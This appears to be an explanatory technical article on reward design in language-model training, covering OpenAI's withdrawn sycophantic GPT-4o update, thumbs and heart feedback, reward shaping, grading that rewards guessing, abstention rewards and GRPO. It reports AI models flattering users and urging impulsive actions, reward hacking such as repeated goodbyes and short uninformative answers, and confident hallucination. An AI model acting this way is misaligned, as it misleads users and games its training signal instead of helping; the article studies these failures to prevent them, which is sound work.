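HelpSteer2's annotators read two answers side by side, followed written guidelines and explained their choices. A ChatGPT user can rate an answer with one click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon, or skip rating it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on these clicks. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have.

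### The release and the withdrawal

OpenAI explained the failure in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

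The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing rewards. OpenAI's shorter post describes these ratings as a normal part of shaping its models, so the new part of this change was probably the extra reward.

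Before the release, results had generally looked good in tests on fixed sets of prompts and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no pre-release test measured it. OpenAI launched the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because thumbs were among the measures OpenAI used in such tests, and a model trained to collect thumbs-up should do well on that measure.

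OpenAI knew what it had changed and that the released model was more sycophantic, but it was less sure of the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed once they were combined. It believed that together the changes had weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post gives the weights of the rewards or compares versions trained with one change left out, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from those ratings.

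OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. In the shorter post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

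### What a thumb measures

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is one bit of information about how an answer felt at that moment to a user who chose to rate it. It doesn't compare the answer with an alternative, and users usually give it before they can find out whether the advice was any good.

An answer that satisfies fewer people can get a higher approval rate if the people it satisfies are more likely to click. In an invented example, 1,000 people read each of two answers. The plain answer satisfies 600 of them, of whom 1% click thumbs-up, and disappoints 400, of whom 2% click thumbs-down. It gets 6 thumbs up and 8 down, an approval rate of 43%. The more effusive answer satisfies only 500, but 3% of those click thumbs-up, while 2% of the 500 disappointed readers click thumbs-down. It gets 15 thumbs up and 10 down, an approval rate of 60%.

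Meta found further distortions while building chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users often gave no thumb to a clarifying question but rewarded the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict thumbs favoured long answers over questions. Thumbs-up also clustered at the end of conversations, among thanks and good-nights. The share of positive thumbs differed so much between uses, such as romantic role play and image generation, that the predictor could predict thumbs well by recognising the type of conversation. It also relied too heavily on the mood of earlier turns. If a predictor adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt, that amount cancels out in training, but a predictor that has learned mainly such additions is poor at identifying the better answer.

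Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings teaches a model to flatter only if users tend to rate flattering answers higher. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used an AI judge to grade how strongly answers validated the user in three sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's data, crowd workers preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. In many cases the user was right and deserved agreement. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in the Arena votes, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Arena votes are the closest of the three to ChatGPT's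 feedback because they come from ordinary users judging as they please, although those users compare answers instead of giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a reward model learns from comparisons to reward agreement, and how optimising the policy against it then amplifies agreement, including with false premises. In Anthropic's data, the split of 35.5 to 24.9, leaving out ties, gives odds of 1.43, or a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.35. If a reward model gave agreement an advantage of that size, optimising the penalised objective with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35.

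A newer study also gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. However, they tested synthetic profiles rather than ChatGPT's own memory.

### How an added reward overturns an existing one

Suppose, again as an invented example, that a candid answer has a primary reward of 0.6 and a thumbs-up rate of 0.5, while a flattering one has 0.4 and 0.9. The developer adds the thumbs-up rate with weight w:

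total = primary reward + w × thumbs-up rate

The candid answer scores 0.2 higher on the primary reward and 0.4 lower on thumbs, so the order flips when w passes 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The last column of the table shows the result of the penalised objective when both answers start equally likely and β is 0.1.

| Weight of the thumb | Candid total | Flattering total | Flattering answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
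| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 73% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 88% |

At a weight of 0.25, the candid answer still scores higher, but the share of flattery more than doubles. A developer who checks only which answer scores higher would miss that increase.

The same arithmetic shows how changes that look safe separately can fail together, as OpenAI suspected. With only the thumbs signal added, at w = 0.4, the candid answer still wins, 0.80 to 0.76. Suppose another change raises the flattering answer's primary reward from 0.4 to 0.45. Without the thumbs signal, the candid answer wins, 0.60 to 0.45. With both changes, the flattering answer wins, 0.81 to 0.80.

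Meta has varied such a weight in a live product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, treating a message without a heart as a negative example, and then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own prompts, so the weights set how much each reward influenced the model relative to the others, and the rewards were not added into a total for each answer.

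| Weight of hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase at the higher weight is much more certain than the increase at the lower weight, which has a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. Answers became more cheerful but not longer, and hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and casual chat.

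The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart, because users often leave one as they sign off. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still writing. Across ten earlier models, the heart predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts they received. None of those models had been trained directly for hearts, so the correlation could not show how well the predictor would work once training started to exploit it.

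Han and colleagues showed that a small weight on a user reaction can change a deployed model's manner and reduce its score on another reward. They measured hearts, tone, helpfulness and safety, but not whether the model agreed with more false claims. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

### Making a good answer pass on every score

The log-sigmoid transformation of 2024, described earlier, offers a related remedy. Wang and colleagues replace each reward r with the logarithm of the probability of beating a reference answer, whose score is r_ref:

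u = log σ( r − r_ref )

Adding two transformed rewards therefore multiplies two probabilities. If the judgements of a given answer are independent, the product is the probability that the answer beats its reference on both qualities. With β = 1, the penalised objective then multiplies each answer's old probability by this product.

The transformation is simpler for a reward model trained on thumbs, because its score is already the log-odds of a thumbs-up. With a reference score of zero, the transformed reward is the logarithm of the thumbs-up rate. In the invented example, suppose 0.6 and 0.4 are now the probabilities that the candid and flattering answers beat the primary reward's reference. Multiplying these by the thumbs-up rates gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the candid answer and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the flattering one. The flattering answer still scores higher, but training at β = 1 would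 multiply its odds against the candid answer by only 1.2, compared with 4 if the developer added the untransformed log-odds.

The transformation limits how much a high score on one signal can compensate for a low score on the other, because a product of probabilities can't exceed its smaller factor. If the flattering answer's probability on the primary reward fell below 0.30, it would lose even if every user gave it a thumbs-up. With untransformed log-odds, a high enough score on one signal can make up for any deficit on the other.

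The developer still has to decide how much the thumbs-up rate matters, and does this by choosing the reference rate. Suppose a thumbs-up rate of 30% counts as good enough. Centring on that rate turns the candid answer's 50% into 70% and the flattering answer's 90% into 95%. The products become 0.42 for the candid answer and 0.38 for the flattering one, so the candid answer scores higher. A lower reference makes a signal level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other signal.

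Wang and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness against the best of nine weighted sums. An answer counted as a success only if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better both in reinforcement learning and when the researchers picked the best of up to 191 sampled answers. It did better even for models that had moved little from the starting point. There was not yet much gaming to prevent in those models, which suggests that their gain came from requiring both qualities. The researchers scored the results with a larger reward model fitted to the same human comparisons, so the test would not reveal a bias in those comparisons.

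### Rewards that level off

The log-sigmoid has an upper bound but no lower bound. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability itself, σ(r − r_ref), which stays between 0 and 1.

| Score minus reference | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 5 | −0.01 | 0.99 |

They argue that a reward should be bounded, rise quickly at first and then level off. They are mainly concerned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards and uses its predictions as the baseline. Very large rewards destabilise the critic's predictions and, through them, the policy's updates. The quick rise happens early in training, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and its first answers score close to the reference.

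The levelling off also restores some of the effect of the KL penalty, whose coefficient β was only 0.005 in the main experiment. If one answer scores 5 above the reference and another scores 6 above it, the optimal policy under the untransformed reward changes their relative odds by a factor of exp(200). The sigmoid shrinks the gap in reward from 1 to 0.004 and the factor to about 2.3.

In that experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 examples and compared their method with the untransformed reward and seven alternatives. After one pass through the data, an AI judge compared each model's answers with those of the starting model, correcting for length. The model trained on the untransformed reward won only 0.1% of comparisons. The win rate was 47.6% with the log-sigmoid, 60.7% with averaging the parameters of five reward models, 67.0% with rescaling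 rewards between their running minimum and maximum, and 70.8% with the sigmoid. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average scored zero, probably because those limits rise along with the rewards.

A second pass of training lowered the win rates of the sigmoid's two closest rivals, while the sigmoid's held up. The reward model's predicted preference matched the AI judge's verdicts up to about 80%, then diverged from them. This supports levelling off the reward at high scores, since the highest scores were the least reliable. Two of the researchers also judged 200 pairs from another run and preferred the trained model in 70% and 71.5% of them, close to the 68.5% from that run's AI judge.

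How much the sigmoid helps depends on the model and the training algorithm. With PPO on another dataset, the untransformed reward led to collapse on Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B but not on Qwen3-4B, where the sigmoid made little difference. The effect was also smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. The sigmoid slowed the decline on Llama, with a final win rate of about 62% compared with 52%, but finished slightly behind the untransformed reward on Qwen, with 81% compared with 84%. Fu and colleagues also found that the sigmoid did little to improve the best version saved during a run. It mainly gives developers more time to stop training before the model deteriorates. A stronger KL penalty also helped, so part of the sigmoid's large lead may be due to how weak the penalty was.

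Bounds don't settle conflicts between rewards. Both signals in the invented example already lay between 0 and 1, and flattery still overtook candour.

### Training on one model and checking with two

Meta keeps thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings out of the reinforcement-learning reward for its character chatbots. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions built from early 2024 to April 2025. Trained annotators compared answers on how engaging they were, and the team fitted two kinds of preference model to the results. A pointwise model scores each answer separately, while a pairwise model compares two answers and picks the better one. Only the pointwise model's scores guide reinforcement learning. Before a release, the team uses both kinds of model to estimate how often the new version's answers beat the old version's. A difference between the two estimates may reveal a quirk of the pointwise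 model.

Version 12's estimated win rate jumped to 70.7% on conversations from real users but fell to 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. In a seven-day A/B test, the measure of how many users engaged barely changed (+0.05%), and the measure of how much they engaged fell by 2.9%. Emoji use also surged. Because of these results, the team now treats a large difference between the two win rates as a warning, aims for about 60% and regards anything above 65% as suspect. Versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, and engagement improved again. This is encouraging, but it was not a controlled test because the team also changed its data and annotation guidelines.

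Thumbs ratings still play a smaller role. To build examples for the model to imitate, the system samples several answers to a prompt and keeps the best if it scores high enough. The ranking depends partly on predictions of whether the user will give a thumbs-up and whether they will continue the conversation. The model can still pick up users' biases this way, but it isn't updated step by step to raise the predicted number of thumbs-ups.

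The pointwise and pairwise models learn from the same annotators' comparisons, so checking one against the other can reveal a fault in one model but not a preference that the annotators share. The A/B tests measure engagement, which flattery might well increase. OpenAI's update had passed such a test, and detecting its sycophancy would have required measuring it directly.

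## Right-or-wrong grading and the incentive to guess

A program can check the answers to many questions, so their scores need not depend on whether users liked the reply. The usual check gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so flattery doesn't raise the score, and "I don't know" earns the same 0 as an error. Developers use this binary grading as a reward in training and as the main score on most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

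Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why language models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Why guessing pays

The argument assumes that some possible answer to each question earns 1 and that every form of "I don't know" earns 0. The model knows these rules but not the right answer, so the most it can do is give each possible answer a probability p of being correct. The expected score of an answer is then

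p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Abstaining scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. Since one of the possible answers is right, at least one has a positive probability of being correct, and guessing it has a positive expected score. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice. Even a birthday picked at random scores 1/365 on average.

The small gains from guessing add up over a whole test. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that abstains when unsure scores 60 and makes no errors. The one that always guesses scores about 70 and makes about 30 errors, yet ranks higher on a leaderboard.

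A binary reward has a similar effect in training. Suppose a policy gives four replies to a question: a lucky correct guess, two wrong guesses and "I don't know". The average reward is 0.25, so the correct guess has an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others −0.25. The update therefore reinforces the lucky guess and discourages the honest reply as much as the wrong ones. If all three guesses are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the update does nothing to discourage guessing.

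### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 to see how common binary grading is. Eight came from two widely used leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions. Nine of the ten use binary grading and give no credit for abstaining, although one of the nine, IFEval, combines true/false verdicts on separate instructions.

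The exception is WildBench, in which an AI judge scores answers to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, a reply that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Kalai and colleagues examined a small sample of ten benchmarks, which they chose for their influence. HELM's wider collection includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, and Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. But these results don't count towards the main scores that developers advertise. The researchers therefore doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help much, and propose changing how existing benchmarks score abstentions and errors.

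### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose a correct answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer now costs k points. The expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) k

This is positive when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To place the break-even point at a chosen confidence t, set t = k/(1 + k) and solve for the penalty:

k = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) With t = 0.75, an answer that has a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. At an 80% chance, the expected score is +0.2. In the two-model example, the model that abstains still scores 60, while the one that guesses drops from 70 to 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

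Partial credit for abstaining creates the same threshold. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" t, answering has the higher expected score when p is greater than t. Multiplying the penalty scores by 1 − t and adding t gives the partial-credit scores. With the same β, though, the penalty scheme's scores count ten times as much relative to the KL penalty at t = 0.9, because they range from −9 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1.

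Some school examinations, including India's JEE and the American AMC mathematics contests, have used penalties of this kind and explained them to candidates. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to do the same by stating the threshold t in the prompt. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers readily may score higher when the penalty is small, and one that abstains more often may score higher when it is large, so no model is best in general. If the prompt states t, a single model could be best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers.

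### Rewarding honest confidence

A model could also state its confidence and leave the decision about whether to trust the answer to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

When the answer has a true chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

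p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The squared difference on the right is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so the expected reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

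The squared error is known as the Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If it were the only reward, a model could game it by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which has no squared error. Adding the correctness term removes this advantage. This doesn't work with the logarithmic rule, another proper scoring rule, because its penalties have no limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 50% would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for an answer known to be wrong and given zero confidence.

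Training on the Brier-based reward of Damani and colleagues amounts to training on the partial-credit scheme at every threshold at once, with equal weight. Suppose that, after the model states q, someone draws t uniformly at random from 0 to 1, accepts the answer if q is greater than t, and otherwise records an abstention worth t. The average score is qc + (1 − q²)/2. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2qc − q², which is the expanded form of the Brier-based reward.

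Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining two passages, and removed one or both passages from two thirds of the examples so that certainty was often unjustified. The last two columns show averages over six other test sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence.

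| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the combined reward lowered accuracy by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The model trained on the binary reward had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what a model would get by claiming 100% confidence every time and being right 63% of the time. Its confidence also did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training a second large model to predict whether the first was right worked almost as well on HotpotQA, but was more expensive.

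Results on mathematics were similar, with the calibration error falling from 0.26 to 0.10. One variant was first trained to imitate a few hundred written examples of reasoning about uncertainty. It had the best calibration on mathematics, but its accuracy on other subjects fell sharply, perhaps because the imitation stage erased some of what it had learned earlier.

### Credit for abstaining

Binary scores don't have to penalise abstention. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward called Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). A second model compares the whole answer with documents retrieved from the web and gives 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the same 1 as a correct answer.

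On reward alone, abstaining is now never worse than answering, and a model could get full reward by abstaining on every question. The KL penalty gives it a reason to keep answering. As with any pass/fail reward, ideal training with a very small β removes the failing replies and keeps the passing ones, here correct answers and abstentions, in the same ratio to each other as before. The model therefore becomes more likely to abstain mainly on questions it used to get wrong. If it used to answer a question correctly 60% of the time, wrongly 35% and with "I don't know" 5%, it ends at 92% correct and 8% abstaining. If it was correct only 2% of the time, wrong 93% and abstained 5%, it ends at 29% correct and 71% abstaining.

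Chen and colleagues' experiments followed this pattern. They trained Qwen3-8B on real user requests and tested it on PopQA, which asks for facts about people and things, many of them obscure, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 18% | 49% | 44% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
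| "I don't know" | 8% | 55.2% | 1% | 27.5% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |
| Accuracy when forced to answer | 20.2% | 20.6% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

On PopQA, the model lost about one correct answer for every 18 errors it avoided, and on GPQA about one for every five. Accuracy when the model was forced to answer didn't fall, so it had not forgotten the facts. By the standard of t = 0.5, it still answered too often on PopQA. Its errors outnumbered its correct answers, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

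The model also became more selective in longer answers. When it wrote biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. A competing reward based on the percentage of supported claims also reduced errors, but it lowered the AlpacaEval score from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under Binary RAR. Models trained on that percentage tended to pad answers with irrelevant truths or stick to safe generalities. Binary RAR could be gamed too. In one test with β = 0.001, the model raised its reward by giving very short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

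In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" scored *a*, which ranged from −0.5 to 0.3 in the main experiment. If *p* is the probability of being correct, answering has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, which is higher than the reward for abstaining when *p* exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

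| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstain | Qwen 4B: correct / wrong / abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6% | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0% |

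At an abstention reward of −0.5, the break-even confidence is 25%, the same as the chance of guessing correctly among four options, and neither model abstained. Higher rewards led to more abstention, as expected from the break-even calculation. But at a reward of 0, Qwen made almost as many errors as the untrained model, and its accuracy was about ten points lower. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

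Granite's collapse into constant abstention earned almost as much reward as answering selectively would have. With a reward of 0.3 per abstention, abstaining on everything earns 30 points per 100 questions, while the more selective Granite model from the row above would have earned only about 32. After the collapse, every advantage is zero, so training can't bring answers back.

A reward for abstaining can't work if the model never abstains during training. Granite almost never answered "I don't know" to open-ended mathematics problems, either before or after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. Jha and colleagues then taught it to abstain by having it imitate examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After further training with an abstention reward of −0.5, it answered 35% of problems correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 39%. The model without the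 imitation stage answered 66% correctly and 34% wrongly. Abstention training was therefore accompanied by a fall of eight percentage points in wrong answers and 31 points in correct ones. The imitation stage may not account for the whole loss of correct answers, because the reward also differed.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues' proposal works only if models adjust to the threshold, t, that they read. The peer-reviewed version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes a test of four leading models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the models abstained more as t rose, but that at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below a model that always abstains.

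Moon ran a more detailed test on four families of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training. Moon told each model to abstain if its chance of being correct was below t, and said that abstaining would earn t. In some versions of the prompt, Moon also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate over 500 short factual questions.

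| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect on abstention, so a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is applying the threshold. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, and the models answered some questions at a higher threshold that they had declined at a lower one. A model that follows the rule with stable beliefs can't do this, but it happened on 13.5% of questions on average and 40% in the worst case.

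The models' poor knowledge of their own chances of being correct doesn't fully explain this. Moon also showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (switching between abstaining and answering exactly at the threshold), the small models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they answered questions in the ordinary way, with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rate by only about three points.

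A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used labelled questions to convert the probability the model gave to "True" into a chance of being right, and withheld answers whose chance was t or less. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5, but the two were indistinguishable at 0.75. When Moon fitted the conversion on trivia questions and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the result was worse than always abstaining.

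Training on stated thresholds gave mixed results. Moon trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on questions with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but over 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. Training on four thresholds made the model answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same added sentence still brought back nearly all the answers.

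Moon's models had at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the tests used them as released. The results therefore don't show how much training for benchmarks with stated thresholds would improve larger models. For current models, though, stating a threshold in the prompt is an unreliable way to control how cautiously they answer.

### Choosing how cautious a model should be

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. However, a model that always abstains is useless, even though it avoids every error.

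Whether extra caution improves a model depends on t. At the highest reward for abstaining, Jha and colleagues' Qwen model gave 17.4 percentage points fewer correct answers and 17.0 points fewer wrong ones. If a wrong answer loses one point, as at t = 0.5, the score per 100 questions falls by 0.4. If it loses three points, as at t = 0.75, the score rises from −16.5 to 17.1.

Kalai and colleagues concede that the right penalty for an error would reflect the harm it causes, which varies with the problem, the application and the user. They accept arbitrary or even random thresholds on benchmarks, provided the prompt states them. Stating the threshold makes a test fair, but people rarely tell a model how sure it should be in ordinary use, so developers still have to choose a default. A single penalty also treats a wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose alike, and it doesn't account for hedged answers,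 omitted details or clarifying questions, which may serve a user better than a guess or a refusal.

### Confident errors with other causes

Kalai and colleagues explain that changing the grading would leave several sources of error in place. The first stage of training, next-token prediction, can produce errors even if every statement in the training text is true. Their proof compares writing true statements with the simpler task of classifying statements as valid or invalid when half are of each kind. A model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on the simpler task. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can do no better than chance at classifying those it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

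Other errors come from models that are poorly suited to a task. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counted one. False statements in the training text also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors survive later training because of how models are graded. Their 2025 paper supports this with the incentive argument and the benchmark survey, but doesn't include an experiment that trains models under different grading rules.

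Later experiments confirm that rewards affect guessing, but suggest that overconfidence has other causes too. Damani and colleagues found that their model was already badly overconfident on HotpotQA before training. Training with a binary reward lowered its calibration error there from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose, and increased the error only on other tasks. Moon measured overconfidence on multiple-choice questions before and after training on preferences between answers. It rose in all four model families, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. The training algorithm can also contribute, because GRPO, which most of these experiments used, divides each advantage by the spread of scores in its group.

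## Scoring each answer relative to its group: GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) judges each answer against the group of answers sampled for the same prompt. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, and it spread after DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model. GRPO replaces PPO's critic with a simpler baseline, the group's average score, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

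advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For the earlier scores of 2, 4, 5 and 5, it is 1.22, so dividing by it changes the advantages from −2, 0, +1 and +1 to −1.63, 0, +0.82 and +0.82.

The checker or judge still marks each answer by itself, and the comparison happens afterwards, in the arithmetic. (In other schemes an AI judge ranks the answers against one another, so the reward itself depends on the rest of the group.)

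### A fixed mean and spread

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9, 9.1 | 9.025 | 0.043 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.75 | 3.03 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

In the first group, four excellent answers have scores that differ by a tenth of a point, a difference a judge might well reverse on a second reading. The second group has one good answer and three bad ones. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, so they have equally strong effects on the policy.

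Shifting or stretching a group's scores doesn't change the advantages, because the mean and standard deviation change to match. Adding a point to every score has no effect, as with any baseline. Shrinking all the gaps on one prompt to a tenth of their size has no effect either, so prompts with bunched scores keep their influence. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise as much as real differences in quality. If four answers are equally good but the judge's scores vary by a few hundredths, the advantages are as large as if the differences were real.

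GRPO therefore imposes a forced distribution in a limited sense. Every group with any difference in its scores ends up with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whatever the quality of the answers, but the shape of the distribution still depends on the scores. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, while two passes and two fails become +1 and −1. Stretching a scale unevenly can therefore still change the advantages. The largest advantage any answer can get in a group of G is √(G−1), which happens when all the other answers tie below it.

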